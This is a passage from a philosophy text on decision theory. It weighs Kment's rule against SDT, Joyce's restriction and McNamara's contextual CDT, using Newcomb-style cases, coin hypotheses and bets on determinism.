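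The criticism still holds after this correction. The table shows that SDT still recommends raising her hand, whatever her credence in P. This is because of the third hypothesis, that only raising her hand would win. That hypothesis is true whenever the coin landed heads, so SDT keeps all of it for both acts, including the part in which P rules out the act being evaluated. SDT would give the right advice if heads had a chance below one third and her credence in P were 0.5, so the counterexample is narrower than Kment suggests.

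SDT could avoid the mistake by using states that specify both P and the coin, which would give Kment's values. But finer states would also make it recommend one-boxing to determinists who face a fallible predictor, a result Kment accepts. The choice between the theories depends largely on whether one would rather accept bad advice about the coin or the recommendation that determinists one-box.

Kment also objects that SDT doesn't give Ahmed's two problems a unified solution. It handles Alice's case by excluding pairs, but it can handle the physicist's only with one of the separate repairs from Williamson and Sandgren. Kment's rule applies one formula to both. This simplicity is an advantage, but the case of the physicist who expects to affirm D shows that the unified solution is incomplete.

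### Joyce's restriction and McNamara's response

Joyce's no-decision reply also restricts the worlds, but it discards every background state that settles the choice, whereas Kment keeps such a state for the act it determines. They therefore disagree about Betting on the Past 3, where Joyce would recommend Bet 1. Kment thinks the reasons for taking Bet 2 when determinism is certain apply here too.

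Kment's rule also gives sensible advice about the bet on determinism that caused trouble for Joyce, as long as the agent's credence in determinism stays high on the assumption that either bet fits the facts it cannot affect.

McNamara thinks Kment's theory abandons CDT, and questions part of its motivation. Kment calls it wishful thinking to consider worlds that the agent is certain are not actual. McNamara is unsure that such worlds are irrelevant in every decision, since relevance depends on context. McNamara adds that Kment's objection doesn't apply to contextual CDT, which uses only worlds the agent thinks might be actual.

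That second point limits what Fixity can establish. McNamara's agent is certain of determinism and still takes both boxes when the predictor is fallible. If the past determines that she will one-box, the theory evaluates two-boxing at a world with a different past but the same money in the box, and for all she knows that world is actual. So she never gives up an unaffected fact that she is certain of. Fixity rules out two-boxing only if the unaffected facts also guarantee that the prediction is correct. To recommend one-boxing to determinists who face an ordinary predictor, Kment needs the further claim that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it fits the unaffected facts.
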